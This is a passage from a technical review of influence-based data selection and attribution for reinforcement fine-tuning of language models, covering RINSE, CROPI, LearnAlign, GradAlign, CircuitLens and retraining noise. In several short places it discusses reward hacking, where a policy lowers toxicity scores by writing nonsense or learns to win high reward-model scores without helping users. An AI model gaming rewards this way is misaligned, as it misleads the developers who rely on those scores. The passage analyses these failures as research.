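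The RL-IF recursion treats the loss on a rollout as independent of the policy that sampled it, so it seems to count this part of the effect twice. If so, the 33 per cent in the example would be closer to the truth than the 24 per cent. But new rollouts would still have different advantages, and in control tasks they would reach different situations.

### How well the scores predict real deletions

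Liu and colleagues compared the scores with the results of retraining on Ant and on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They trained for two rounds. Then, for each of 100 random groups of 4,096 samples, they removed the group and retrained 32 times, sampling new rollouts every time. They repeated this with three random seeds, for a total of 9,600 retraining runs per task.

| Method | LDS on Ant | LDS on HalfCheetah |
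|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| TracIn | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| RL-IF, optimisation effect only | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| RL-IF with the sampling effect | 0.19 | 0.22 |

These correlations are low. If the predicted and actual effects are roughly normally distributed, an LDS of 0.19 means the method picks the more harmful of two random deletions 56 per cent of the time, and 0.22 corresponds to 57 per cent. TracIn gets 52 and 55 per cent, and a coin toss would get 50. Noise in the retraining runs must lower the correlations somewhat, so the true relationship may be stronger. But a developer couldn't use such scores to decide between two particular deletions. The scores could still be useful for filtering, where many small improvements in the data add up.

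Including the sampling effect made no visible difference on either robot, but it did on FrozenLake. There, Liu and colleagues compared the scores directly with leave-one-out effects over two rounds, using 256 retraining runs and new rollouts. The correlation was 0.69 with the sampling effect, 0.46 without it, and 0.54 for TracIn. The 0.46 and 0.54 figures have standard errors of about 0.16, so the ranking isn't certain.

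One possible explanation is that FrozenLake has a lower curvature than Ant (1.3 versus 2,400) and a learning rate 50 times as high. Liu and colleagues gauge how much sampling should matter by multiplying the learning rate by the typical length of ∇log P and dividing by the curvature. The result for FrozenLake was about 18,000 times that for Ant. They did not report this figure for a language model, so it's unclear which of the two tasks RLHF resembles more.

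With the later rollouts held fixed, RL-IF's correlation with the measured effects was high and declined slowly as the window grew from one round to five. TracIn also did well over one round but failed over longer windows. This suggests that much of RL-IF's advantage comes from following a response's effect through later updates, which TracIn doesn't do.

### Filtering several rounds at once

RINSE, the filter that Liu and colleagues built on these scores, works on a window of rounds:

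1. Train normally for up to five rounds, and end the window early if the average return falls.
2. Score every sample in the window by its effect on the policy at the end, using only the optimisation effect.
3. Drop a fixed share of the samples with negative scores, usually the worst tenth.
4. Go back to the policy from the start of the window and train it again on the remaining rollouts.

The last step samples nothing new within the window, so the replay effect is the right one to use when choosing what to drop. We therefore can't infer from RINSE's success whether the sampling effect is small.

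RINSE uses a variant of PPO that replaces clipping with a penalty. The penalty grows as the policy moves away from the one that sampled the rollouts. This avoids the kinks that clipping puts in the objective.

Liu and colleagues compared RINSE with IIF on six control tasks. They used the same discard share for both methods and chose it to suit IIF. The table shows the rollouts and time each method needed to reach 90, 95 and 100 per cent of ordinary PPO's best return, averaged over these three levels. Ordinary PPO is set to 100, and lower is better.

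| Task | Rollouts, IIF | Rollouts, RINSE | Time, IIF | Time, RINSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 86 | 75 | 110 | 103 |
| HalfCheetah | 58 | 45 | 75 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 53 | 50 | 76 | 90 |
| BipedalWalker | 75 | 47 | 95 | 68 |
| Hopper | 72 | 64 | 95 | 89 |
| FrozenLake | 64 | 54 | 133 | 116 |

The paper reports RINSE needed 42.8 per cent fewer rollouts than PPO on average, although the values in its table give 44 per cent. The time savings were much smaller. RINSE was slower than PPO on FrozenLake and slightly slower on Ant, and it was slower than IIF on LunarLander. With only three runs per method, some of these differences may be noise.

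The policies trained with RINSE also reached higher returns. Their best average return on BipedalWalker was 146, compared with 111 for IIF and 48 for ordinary PPO. On Ant, it was more than twice PPO's, but the standard error was large.

Scoring the samples and training a second time added between 62 and 128 per cent to the time per round. Simulated robots produce rollouts quickly. On Ant, sampling took 1.5 seconds of a 19-second round, so needing fewer rollouts saved little time by itself. The trade-off could be better for language models that write long responses. In the mathematics experiment by Zhu and colleagues, sampling took most of the time. If RINSE's extra work took about 1.2 times as long as ordinary training, as it did on Ant, it would add 12 per cent to each step of that experiment.

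Some of the gain depends on where the window ends. With fixed-length windows, learning was slow and erratic on Ant and BipedalWalker. Longer windows helped up to four or five rounds, after which the benefit levelled off or slightly reversed, probably because the policy in the second pass had moved too far from the policies that produced the rollouts. Dropping too much data also hurt. On HalfCheetah, removing half or all of the samples with negative scores gave lower final returns than no filtering.

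### Less toxic text with two-round windows

Liu and colleagues also repeated the toxicity experiment with GPT-Neo 2.7B. Each round used 64 prompts, and RINSE's windows covered two rounds. They approximated the curvature with products of gradients to save time.

RINSE matched the lowest toxicity that ordinary PPO reached in less than a third of the time PPO took and less than half the time IIF took, even though each RINSE step took about one and a half times as long as a PPO step. Toxicity was judged on 200 prompts from a different dataset, by a different detector.

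A policy can also lower its toxicity score by writing nonsense or repeating harmless phrases. The team therefore compared text from RINSE and the baseline at the same level of toxicity. They measured perplexity with GPT-2 Large, a separate language model. Perplexity is lower when text is more predictable to the model, and the median was 43 for RINSE and 51 for the baseline. RINSE's text also had more varied word sequences and slightly less repetition. These are rough measures of quality, but they give no sign that RINSE reduced toxicity by producing worse text.

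### How IIF did in the second test

The RINSE experiments also test IIF, with some of the same authors as Hu and colleagues' original study but different settings. The original study used PPO with clipping. The re-test used PPO with a penalty, but on FrozenLake the best penalty was zero, so nothing in the objective restrained the updates. The two studies share three control tasks. The table compares what IIF needed to match ordinary PPO's best return. The original savings in rounds are calculated from the running times that Hu and colleagues report.

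| Task | Saving in rounds, original | Saving in rollouts, re-test | Change in time, original | Change in time, re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 21% | 49% | −31% | +5% |
| LunarLander | 42% | 45% | −44% | −20% |
| BipedalWalker | 28% | 26% | −29% | −6% |

The claim that IIF learns from fewer rollouts held up well in the re-test, even though the objective and several training settings had changed, but most of the time savings disappeared. In the original experiments, a round of IIF took slightly less time than a round of PPO, because dropping records saved more time than scoring them took. Judging by the re-test's figures, a round of IIF took roughly 1.25 to 2 times as long as a round of PPO. This suggests that the scores were computed more slowly, not that they were worse, so a developer's time savings will depend heavily on the implementation.

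The gap was larger for the language model. Hu and colleagues reported that IIF matched ordinary PPO in about a sixth of the time. In the re-test, the speeds relative to RINSE suggest that IIF was only about one and a half times as fast as PPO. Some of the original speed-up came from dropping half the responses. The re-test dropped at most a tenth, so it could save very little time that way. It also used smaller batches and trained with LoRA, so the two speed-ups aren't directly comparable.

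## Which prompts are worth training on?

Filtering responses saves little time when sampling takes up most of it, because the policy has to write a response before anyone can score it. Choosing prompts could save more, since a developer who skips a prompt doesn't sample any responses to it. But a prompt is harder to score than a response. A response has a fixed text and a reward, so one backward pass gives its gradient. A prompt's gradient is the policy gradient, an average over everything the current policy might write in reply:

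g(x) = E[R(y) ∇ log π(y | x)]

By the same reasoning as in TracIn, a small step on prompt x raises the expected return on a validation prompt x′ roughly in proportion to g(x) · g(x′). We have to estimate both gradients from sampled responses, which go out of date as the policy changes.

### Difficulty and direction

Most research on choosing prompts uses mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let p be the pass rate, the probability that the policy solves the problem. Let c be the average of ∇ log π over its correct responses and w the average over its wrong ones. The average over all responses is zero, so p c + (1 − p) w = 0, and the gradient becomes

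g(x) = p(1 − p)(c − w)

The factor p(1 − p) measures difficulty. It is largest when the policy solves the problem half the time, and zero when the policy always or never solves it. The bracketed term is the direction that makes correct responses more likely and wrong ones less likely. Two problems with a pass rate of 50 per cent have the same difficulty factor, but training on one may help the policy solve a validation problem while training on the other does not.

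GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the factor to √(p(1 − p)) in large groups. *Behavior Injection* (2025) derives the same factor for the effect of one GRPO step on another prompt, along with a "co-influence" term that depends on the gradients' directions. The division makes the factor less sensitive to difficulty. For a problem that the policy solves once in eight attempts, it raises the factor from 44 to 66 per cent of its maximum.

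Estimating p, c and w for a whole pool of prompts takes a lot of sampling. When Zhu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with responses limited to 2,048 tokens, a complete training step took about 94 seconds. At that rate, sampling new responses to all 47,000 problems in their training pool would have taken at most nine and a half hours. That upper bound is well above the 5.2 hours of training between one selection of prompts and the next. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, they measured 320 seconds per batch, at which resampling the pool would take about 33 hours.

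### Scoring prompts with old responses

CROPI, Zhu and colleagues' method, avoids resampling. Before training, the developer generates several responses to every prompt with the starting model and stores them with their rewards. Whenever new scores are needed, the developer computes the current policy's gradients on these stored responses. The gradients are called *off-policy* because the responses came from a different policy.

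The current policy would write some of these responses more often than the starting model did, and others less often. The exact correction weights each response by the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies. This ratio is a product over tokens and can become extreme. If the current policy is 5 per cent more likely to choose each token of a 100-token solution, the solution gets a weight of about 131. CROPI weights each token by its own ratio instead, which in this case is only 1.05:

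ĝ(x) = (1/K) Σₖ Aₖ (1/|yₖ|) Σₜ ρₖₜ ∇ log π(yₖₜ)

Here K is the number of stored responses, yₖₜ is token t of response k, ρₖₜ is that token's ratio, and Aₖ is response k's advantage within the stored group. The ratio corrects for how likely the current policy is to choose the next token, but not for how likely it is to have written the text before it. Omitting the second correction is reasonable as long as the two policies stay close, and Zhu and colleagues rely on the drift penalty for that.

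Each gradient has about 1.5 billion entries, so the next step is to shorten it by random projection. In a test on 50 prompts, the team listed the most similar tenth of the other gradients for each one, before and after projection, and the lists agreed only about 13 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. When the team discarded a random 90 per cent of the entries before projecting, agreement rose to nearly 80 per cent. The team suspects this helps because projection amplifies rounding errors in 16-bit arithmetic. The training runs kept only 1 per cent of the entries.

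CROPI then calculates the cosine similarity between each prompt's gradient and the average gradient of up to 100 validation problems. With several validation sets, it ranks the prompts separately for each and adds up the reciprocals of the ranks. This favours prompts that rank at the top for one set over prompts that rank fairly high for all of them. For example, a prompt that ranks first for one set and 10,000th for another scores 1.0001, while a prompt that ranks third for both scores 0.67.

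CROPI trains the policy with GRPO on the top 10 per cent of the pool for 200 steps, then recomputes all the scores for the new policy and selects again.

Prompts that the starting model always or never solved have no gradient in the stored data, so only about 19,000 of the 47,000 prompts could be scored. The other 28,000 remain excluded for the whole run, including hard ones that a later policy could have begun to solve.

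### Reselection matters more than the first ranking

CROPI trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 10 per cent of the data in each stage. It reached 70 per cent accuracy on the targeted tests, which resemble the validation problems, in 2.66 times fewer steps than GRPO on the full dataset. Each selection took 1.2 hours, which reduces the speed-up in time to about 2.2 times. GRPO peaked at 70.2 per cent, so its learning curve was almost flat near the 70 per cent threshold, where a small difference in accuracy corresponds to many steps. With equal computing time, CROPI led by 0.9 percentage points after 12 hours and 0.6 after 24.

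The table gives average accuracy on the targeted tests. Every method except the first trained on 10 per cent of the pool at a time.

| Prompts used | After 500 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| All | 68.04% | 69.42% |
| Random, reselected every 200 steps | 67.29% | 68.04% |
| Highest p(1 − p), selected once | 68.31% | 69.07% |
| Pass rate above 0 and below 1, selected once | 68.35% | 69.26% |
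| Highest influence, selected once | 68.56% | 68.70% |
| Highest influence, reselected every 200 steps (CROPI) | 69.49% | 70.26% |

The fifth row, which the paper lists as a separate baseline called "Influence", is CROPI with a single stage. It ranks the prompts once, using the starting policy, and trains on the same selection throughout. It did better than training on the full dataset at 500 steps but worse at 1,000, so CROPI's advantage depends on repeating the selection during training.

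This may be because the scores went out of date as the policy changed, or because the policy saw the same prompts too often. In 1,000 steps it went through the selected prompts about 27 times, compared with five or six times per stage in CROPI and fewer than three times in total for the full dataset. A run that used the original scores but moved on to the next-best tenth at each stage would help separate these explanations. The random control shows that changing the prompts regularly isn't enough by itself.

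Part of CROPI's lead over random selection may also come from leaving out prompts without a gradient. Choosing once from the prompts with mixed results, without influence scores, beat random reselection by 1.2 points, and CROPI scored another 1.0 point higher. The table has no error bars, so differences of this size may be partly noise. CROPI also beat training on the full dataset on a model with 7 billion parameters, by 1.2 points on the targeted tests and 2.9 on the others.

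### How well do old responses stand in for new ones?

Zhu and colleagues tested the off-policy gradients at one point in training, after 200 steps. They compared the gradients from stored responses with those from new ones on 50 problems that both the starting model and the current policy solved on some attempts but not all. The cosine similarity was above 0.6 for 40 of the problems.

The agreement was much weaker when the gradients were used to rank problems by similarity. For each problem, the team listed the 10 per cent of the set whose gradients were most similar to its own. The lists from stored and new responses overlapped by 28.8 per cent, where chance would give about 10 per cent. Gradients estimated from a few new responses are also noisy, so two lists from new responses would differ too. We don't know by how much, so we can't tell how much of the mismatch comes from the age of the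 stored responses. CROPI compares each prompt with an average over many validation problems, which should be more stable than comparing two individual problems.

The test doesn't cover the last selection in a 1,000-step run, which happens at step 800, when the current policy has had four times as long to move away from the model that generated the responses. *GradAlign* raises the same concern about CROPI because a policy may learn ways of solving problems that never appear in the stored responses, and reweighting old responses can't add them.

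### Agreement with the rest of the training data

*Understanding Data Influence in Reinforcement Finetuning* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RFT-Inf. Unlike CROPI, it needs no validation problems, because it measures influence on the final training reward. It starts from how removing an example would change that reward, works backwards through the optimisation steps, and uses first-order approximations to reduce the result to the alignment between the example's gradient and the average gradient of all training examples. Hu and colleagues score responses against the average of their batch in much the same way, and both methods assume that most of the data pushes the policy in a good direction. Tan and colleagues report higher rewards and faster convergence.

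Several of the same researchers later applied the idea at every step in *Dynamic Important Example Mining for Reinforcement Finetuning* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Their method, DIEM, scores each example by its agreement with the current batch, then chooses weights that maximize the total agreement without changing the length of the update. If this is taken literally, equal weights are already optimal, because no other update of the same length agrees more with the batch gradient than the batch gradient itself. The reported improvements of roughly 1 to 6 per cent would then have to come from a detail of the calculation, such as an approximation in the weights.

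LearnAlign, by Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *LearnAlign*, also uses the training pool as its own target, but adds the pass rate. After a short warm-up on a random subset, the policy answers every prompt several times. The score of prompt i is

pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) × average over j of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) cos(gᵢ, gⱼ)

The cosine removes the effect of gradient length, which would otherwise give short responses higher scores because their gradients tend to be longer. But the cosine alone would rank a nearly solved problem as highly as one the policy is just learning to solve. The factor p(1 − p) restores that distinction.

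In the LearnAlign experiments, training on 1,000 selected problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, gave 77.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 77.0 per cent for the full set. Training on 1,000 of 17,000 harder problems gave an average of 42.4 per cent over five tests, compared with 44.9 per cent for training on all 17,000.

*Towards High Data Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) independently tested LearnAlign on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 20 per cent of the data. LearnAlign beat random selection by 2.4 to 4.5 points on average but fell 3.0 to 3.4 points short of training on the full dataset. It also saved no training time, because all these runs sampled the same number of responses.

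Tang and colleagues' selection method beat LearnAlign by nearly 3 points on each model, without computing any gradients. It chooses prompts whose embeddings (the model's internal representations of the text) differ from one another, then favours those of moderate difficulty. Some caution is appropriate because they were testing a competitor, but the result is plausible because a method that scores each prompt separately can give high scores to many prompts that teach the same thing. CROPI's top 100 prompts were more alike than random ones. When GSM8K provided the validation problems, the share of the top 100 that came from GSM8K's training set rose from 71 to 99 per cent.

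### When half the rewards are coin flips

GradAlign uses a trusted validation set. Each round, it samples new responses to both the validation problems and the candidate training problems, then trains on the candidates whose gradients have the highest cosine similarity with the average validation gradient.

Scoring is practical here because it uses far fewer responses per prompt than training. In the standard setting, the policy writes 16 responses to each of 5,120 candidate prompts, then trains on the best 1,280 with 128 responses each. The team reports about 65 per cent additional computing, although its listed settings give 52 per cent. The higher figure would fit 128 responses per validation problem rather than the listed 16. In CROPI's setting, training uses only eight responses per prompt and the pool is larger than the number of prompts in a stage, so rescoring with new responses would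 take more computing than the training itself.

The most informative experiment replaced the rewards for half of the training problems with coin flips. A coin-flip reward doesn't depend on the response, so the expected gradient is zero, and any sampled gradient is noise that is unlikely to align with the validation gradient. But the apparent pass rate is 50 per cent, which makes the problem look like the ideal difficulty for the policy.

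At the start of training, 17.8 per cent of the problems GradAlign selected were corrupted, compared with 33.5 per cent for LearnAlign and 81.8 per cent for the rule that prefers problems with pass rates closest to 50 per cent. By step 100, all three shares had risen, with GradAlign's reaching 29.9 per cent.

The team also tested an unbalanced pool and a large collection of mostly easy problems from the web. In the unbalanced pool, only 12 per cent of the problems belonged to the target task, an arithmetic game called Countdown. The table gives accuracy on held-out tests.

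| Selection | Coin-flip rewards | Unbalanced pool | Web problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 44.4% | 34.0% | 47.1% |
| LearnAlign | 39.1% | 28.2% | 45.0% |
| Random | 37.2% | 10.4% | 45.0% |
| Pass rate closest to 50% | 15.2% | 15.2% | 44.3% |

GradAlign did best in every test, but by only 2 points on the web problems, which most resemble the data a developer might have. The comparison matched the methods by training steps, not computing time. More steps might not have helped random selection, though, since accuracy with random selection fell after step 120 in one of the web experiments.

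A developer who wants a model to play Countdown could simply select the Countdown problems, and the experiment doesn't compare GradAlign's large gain on Countdown with that approach. It does show that the gradients contain information about which problems are relevant, since 93 per cent of the problems in GradAlign's first selection were Countdown problems. Ten validation problems worked nearly as well as a hundred. In a separate test, training directly on the validation problems raised accuracy on those problems but not on the held-out tests, so selecting other data was worthwhile.

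The four influence methods compare as follows.

| Method | Target gradient | Data needed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROPI | Average over validation problems | Stored responses to every prompt, and new gradients for each stage | 0.8 points above the full dataset after 1,000 steps |
| RFT-Inf | Average over the training data | Gradients of the training examples | Higher reward and faster convergence |
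| LearnAlign | Average over the training data, weighted by p(1 − p) | A warm-up run, then responses and a gradient for every prompt | 3.0 to 3.4 points below the full dataset in an independent test |
| GradAlign | Average over trusted validation problems | New responses to all candidates and validation problems in each round | 7.2 points above random selection with coin-flip rewards |

### Is the pass rate enough?

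Many developers choose prompts by pass rate alone, which needs responses but no gradients. The formula for g(x) suggests this should work when all the problems in the pool have correct answers and teach roughly the same skill, because their directions are then similar and difficulty explains most of the differences in influence. In CROPI's experiment with clean mathematics problems, training on a tenth of the prompts, selected once by pass rate, came within 0.4 points of training on the full dataset.

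The 50 per cent rule fails when the directions differ, and it can't detect coin-flip rewards. It also missed most of the Countdown problems, because the policy solved few of them at first. It did slightly worse than random selection on the web problems. Prompts with a pass rate of 0 or 1 contribute nothing to a GRPO update, so filtering them out is safer than aiming for exactly 50 per cent.

The current policy could already solve most of the problems with the highest influence scores, so their pass rates weren't close to 50 per cent. Zhu and colleagues examined CROPI's top 100 problems for one validation set and found that the current policy's pass rate was 75 per cent at the start and 87 per cent later in training. Over the same period, the selected problems became harder for the starting model, whose pass rate fell from 75 to about 53 per cent. This pattern may partly reflect how CROPI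 computes the scores, because it can only use problems that the starting model sometimes solved.

### Different models may need different prompts

All of these methods are meant to rank prompts from better to worse. Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *CircuitLens* that no fixed ranking exists, because the best choice of prompts depends on the model, the pool and the test.

Their score measures how strongly a training problem activates certain of the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, after correcting for the problem's length. To choose the heads, they switched off each of the 784 in a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and measured how much worse it predicted the text of olympiad problems and of simple arithmetic. They kept 46 heads that mattered particularly for the olympiad problems. Scoring takes one forward pass per problem, while estimating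 pass rates for the same pool took about 66,000 sampled responses.

Training the 7-billion-parameter model on the tenth of problems with the lowest activation gave the best results on three tests of medium difficulty, 1.6 to 2.9 points above random selection, but did 1.6 points worse on a harder competition test. A model with 1.5 billion parameters did better when trained on the problems with the highest activation, scoring 3.0 points higher on one test than when trained on those with the lowest. Chen and colleagues suggest that the smaller model rarely solved the low-activation problems, so its groups of responses had equal rewards and gave it nothing to learn from. When the pool contained only olympiad problems, the choice made no detectable difference.

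The evidence for these reversals is weak. On GSM8K, the lowest tenth beat random selection by 2.0 points over five training runs, but the standard deviation across its runs was 2.5. Selecting by 46 randomly chosen heads worked almost as well on this test, with 85.7 per cent accuracy compared with 85.8.

Two of the other conditions give an idea of how noisy the scores are. One drew its problems from a random tenth of the pool and the other from the full pool, but every run lasted 1,000 steps, enough for only about 1,000 different problems. Both conditions therefore trained on about 1,000 random problems from the same pool, and their average scores should differ only by chance. On one of the five tests, they differed by 2.1 points. Chen and colleagues treat this comparison as evidence that a focused selection beats a larger pool, but it can't show that if both selections are random.

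The general claim is more credible than the particular reversals, because the pass rate, c and w all depend on the policy. CROPI's results support this, since its ranking had to change during training to be useful.

*CircuitLens* also raises a question about RFT-Inf's target, because final training reward had almost no correlation with test accuracy (−0.18) across the 58 training runs. The lowest-activation problems produced one of the lowest training rewards but some of the best test scores. However, the runs used different problems, and a policy earns less reward on harder ones. RFT-Inf uses training reward more fairly because it measures how a single example changes the reward on one fixed set, but an example that raises this reward may still not help on new problems.

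### Reward models instead of answer keys

The experiments with CROPI, LearnAlign, GradAlign and CircuitLens all rewarded correct answers. GradAlign used another language model to judge correctness by comparing each answer with a reference. The formula for a prompt's gradient, the need for repeated selection and the compression of gradients don't depend on where the reward comes from. The compute needed for sampling may be a smaller problem for chatbots. When responses are as short as in Hu and colleagues' toxicity experiment, a developer could score prompts with new responses, as GradAlign does, instead of old ones.

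Other parts depend on rewards being 0 or 1. *GradAlign* proves that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change the expected direction of a prompt's gradient when rewards are binary, and gives a counterexample for other rewards. For example, suppose the policy is equally likely to write three responses, which the reward model scores 0, 1 and 10. The average is 3.7, so raising the expected reward means making the response with a score of 1 less likely. But in groups of two, GRPO's normalized rewards depend only on which response scored higher. The middle response beats the worst one as often as it loses to the best one, so on average GRPO pushes its probability neither up nor down. Leaving out the division when scoring prompts would avoid this problem.

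Pass rates also need a replacement, and the obvious one is the spread of a prompt's rewards. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) shows that the expected gradient is small when a prompt's rewards have a small standard deviation under the current policy. In its experiments, reinforcement learning changed the rewards for such prompts less than for others. But when the rewards come from a reward model, GRPO would cancel much of this effect because it divides by their standard deviation. Two responses that score 1.00 and 1.01 get advantages of −1 and 1, the same as two that score 0 and 10.

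Suppose the chatbot refuses the bank request in all eight responses. An answer checker that rewards refusals would give all eight the same reward, so the prompt would produce no gradient. A reward model would score each refusal slightly differently, and GRPO would rescale these small differences to the same size as large ones. The prompt would then get an influence score, but the score would reflect how the refusals are worded, not whether the chatbot refuses. If training on other prompts later made the chatbot comply, CROPI's stored responses would contain no example of compliance to train against.

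The largest gap in the evidence is how well prompt selection works when the validation rewards are biased. GradAlign's coin flips add random noise but no consistent bias, and its validation problems had reliable answers. A reward model that favours jargon would bias the validation gradient, as it does when scoring responses, and raise the scores of prompts from which the policy can most easily learn to use more jargon. Gong and colleagues used a reward model to judge validation answers, but they selected responses rather than prompts.

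As with InfOES, people could rate the validation responses instead. With CROPI they would need to do so only once, because the starting model writes all the responses before training. Eight responses to each of 100 validation prompts would take 800 ratings, which the developer could reuse at every stage. GradAlign would need new ratings in every round, but only 160 of them for ten validation prompts with 16 responses each. Neither option was tested in these experiments. If the policy later learned a new way to get high scores from the reward model without helping the user, CROPI's old responses wouldn't contain it, so the reused ratings couldn't lower the scores of the prompts that taught it.

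## How can the scores be checked, and where do they fail?

Researchers may claim that influence scores predict the effect of removing data, that filtering by the scores improves training, or that the scores explain a model behaviour. Each claim needs a different test.

| Claim | Direct test | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The scores predict the effect of removal | Remove the data, retrain and compare | Random differences between runs can hide the effect |
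| Filtering by score improves training | Train with the filter, without it, and with random removal | The filter may help for reasons unrelated to removal effects |
| The scores explain a behaviour | Remove the top-ranked data and see whether the behaviour goes away | A ranking that ignores the behaviour may do just as well |

### A good filter doesn't need accurate scores

Most of the evidence from reinforcement learning is about filtering. Testing whether scores predict the effects of removing data takes far more computing, so Hu and colleagues rule out attribution by retraining. But a filter can work well even if its scores predict those effects badly.

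A score can filter a batch well without predicting how much each remaining response matters. Suppose 20 of the 100 responses in a batch have advantages with the wrong sign. A score of −1 for those 20 and +1 for the other 80 would make an excellent filter, but it couldn't predict which of the 80 would hurt the policy most if removed, because they all have the same score. Similarly, in FrozenLake, dropping records with wrong advantages worked about as well as filtering by influence, even though it didn't use gradients to choose the records. A filter can also help by removing irrelevant gradients, as when InfOES drops answers to mathematics problems while training for harmlessness.

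Filtering also changes the size of the update. In the batch of ten responses to the bank request, dropping the refusal with the wrong advantage raised the average gradient from 0.18 to 0.22. For a policy with one parameter, raising the learning rate by 24 per cent would have had the same effect. A fair comparison therefore needs an ordinary training run with a well-tuned learning rate, as well as a run that removes responses at random.

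RINSE is the clearest example of the difference between improving training and accurately predicting the effect of removing data. It needed far fewer rollouts than ordinary PPO, although its scores had an LDS of only about 0.2 on simulated robots. Liu and colleagues report these as separate results, and the training gain is not evidence that the scores predict the effect of removing data any better than the LDS indicates.

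To show that scores explain a behaviour, such as the therapy advice from Anthropic's chatbot, a developer would remove the top-ranked pairs, retrain, and check whether the advice becomes rarer. The developer should compare the result with that of removing the same number of pairs chosen in some other way. Random choice is too easy to beat, since even Nautiyal's ranking by gradient size did better.

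### How many runs it takes to measure one removal

Retraining on the same data with a new random seed changes the result. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned each of its models five times with different seeds. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score of a small Llama model ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found a range of 7.7 percentage points over three seeds for a 35-billion-parameter model, which was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe that it tested.

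Both of these studies used supervised fine-tuning. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compared three nearly identical reinforcement learning runs of an 8-billion-parameter model. Scores on benchmarks with 50 to 127 tasks varied by 2.7 to 5.3 points, but the paper attributes most of this to sampling noise in the evaluation. Testing on more tasks would reduce that noise without further training, but it wouldn't reduce the differences between the trained models.

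Suppose removing some data changes the target by a tenth of the standard deviation between runs. To detect this, a developer trains pairs of models, one with the data and one without. We assume that the differences within pairs are independent and roughly normal, that removal doesn't change the spread between runs, and that evaluation adds no noise. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of pairs is

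n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2(1 − ρ) / 0.1²

where ρ is the correlation between the two models in a pair.

| Correlation within pairs | Pairs needed | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,570 | 3,140 |
| 0.5 | 785 | 1,570 |
| 0.9 | 157 | 314 |

Using the same seed for both models in a pair can raise the correlation, but this probably helps less in reinforcement learning. Once the two policies choose different words, the rest of their responses and the later updates also differ. At the speed Zhu and colleagues measured for short responses, a run of 1,000 steps takes 26 hours. The 3,140 runs needed without any correlation would take more than nine years on the same hardware.

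Removing more data at once makes the effect larger, and an effect ten times as large takes a hundredth as many runs to detect. The LDS tests the removal of groups, but noise still limits how high it can go. Liu and colleagues averaged 32 retraining runs for each group, which leaves a standard error of 0.18 times the standard deviation between runs. If the true effects of the groups had a spread of 0.1 times that standard deviation, a perfect method would get an LDS of slightly less than 0.5.

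### Predicting a distribution of outcomes

Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that poor agreement with leave-one-out retraining often reflects this noise and not a fault in the attribution method. They therefore approximate the distribution of models that retraining would give, instead of predicting the exact result of one run. They train several models with different seeds, follow the steps of each run to estimate how far removing an example would have moved that model, and shift each model by its estimate.

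We can then compare the two distributions by their averages, their variances or their Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one into the other. Suppose every chatbot trained with a preference pair refuses the bank request 70 per cent of the time. Without the pair, half of the chatbots refuse it 60 per cent of the time and half 80 per cent. The average effect of the pair is zero, but the Wasserstein distance is 10 percentage points. The variation between models matters to a developer who will release only one of them.

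In a test on a small network that predicts concrete strength, the retrained models' outputs were closer to the predicted distribution than to the original one. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also point out that ordinary LDS ranks only effects on the average, and they propose versions for other differences between distributions.

*f-INE* (2025) found that influence functions, TracIn and TRAK give inconsistent scores when the training data are reordered. It treats influence as a hypothesis test. An example is influential if the gradient dot products with it are easy to tell apart from those without it, despite the randomness of training.

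All of this requires access to the training process. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2025) suggests a different reference standard for people who have only the finished model. This standard involves training the model further, averaging the results, and measuring how sensitive the model is to each example.

Distributional methods alone don't solve the problem of changing data. Rege treats changes in the data as part of the effect to be measured, not as extra randomness around a fixed dataset. Mlodozeniec and colleagues used only fixed datasets in their experiments.

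### Formulas for the wrong optimizer

Another way to avoid noise between runs is to ask about one particular run. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, remove an example from a single update and repeat the rest of training with exactly the same batches. ("Trajectory" here means the path of the parameters during training, not a rollout.) They then compare the real change in the model with the change that SGD-influence predicts, and divide the error into three kinds:

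- Configuration errors arise when the formula doesn't match how the model was trained, for example because it assumes a different optimizer.
- Algorithm errors come from the straight-line approximation.
- System errors come from rounding and from processors that don't repeat a calculation exactly. They affect retraining too, and were small.

The most important configuration error was assuming plain gradient descent. AdamW, a common version of Adam, keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient (m) and squared gradient (v). It moves the parameter by the learning rate times m/√v, apart from a small pull towards zero.

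In the first step, both averages depend only on the current batch, so the parameter moves by the full learning rate however large the gradient is. If one example supplies 90 per cent of the batch's gradient and the remaining gradient has the same sign, deleting that example leaves the step unchanged, whereas the formula for plain gradient descent predicts a step 90 per cent smaller. The discrepancy is less extreme in later steps because v also reflects earlier batches.

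*AdamW-influence*, the corrected method, tracks how a deletion changes the parameters and both averages. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects for models trained with AdamW.

| Model and training data | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
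| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

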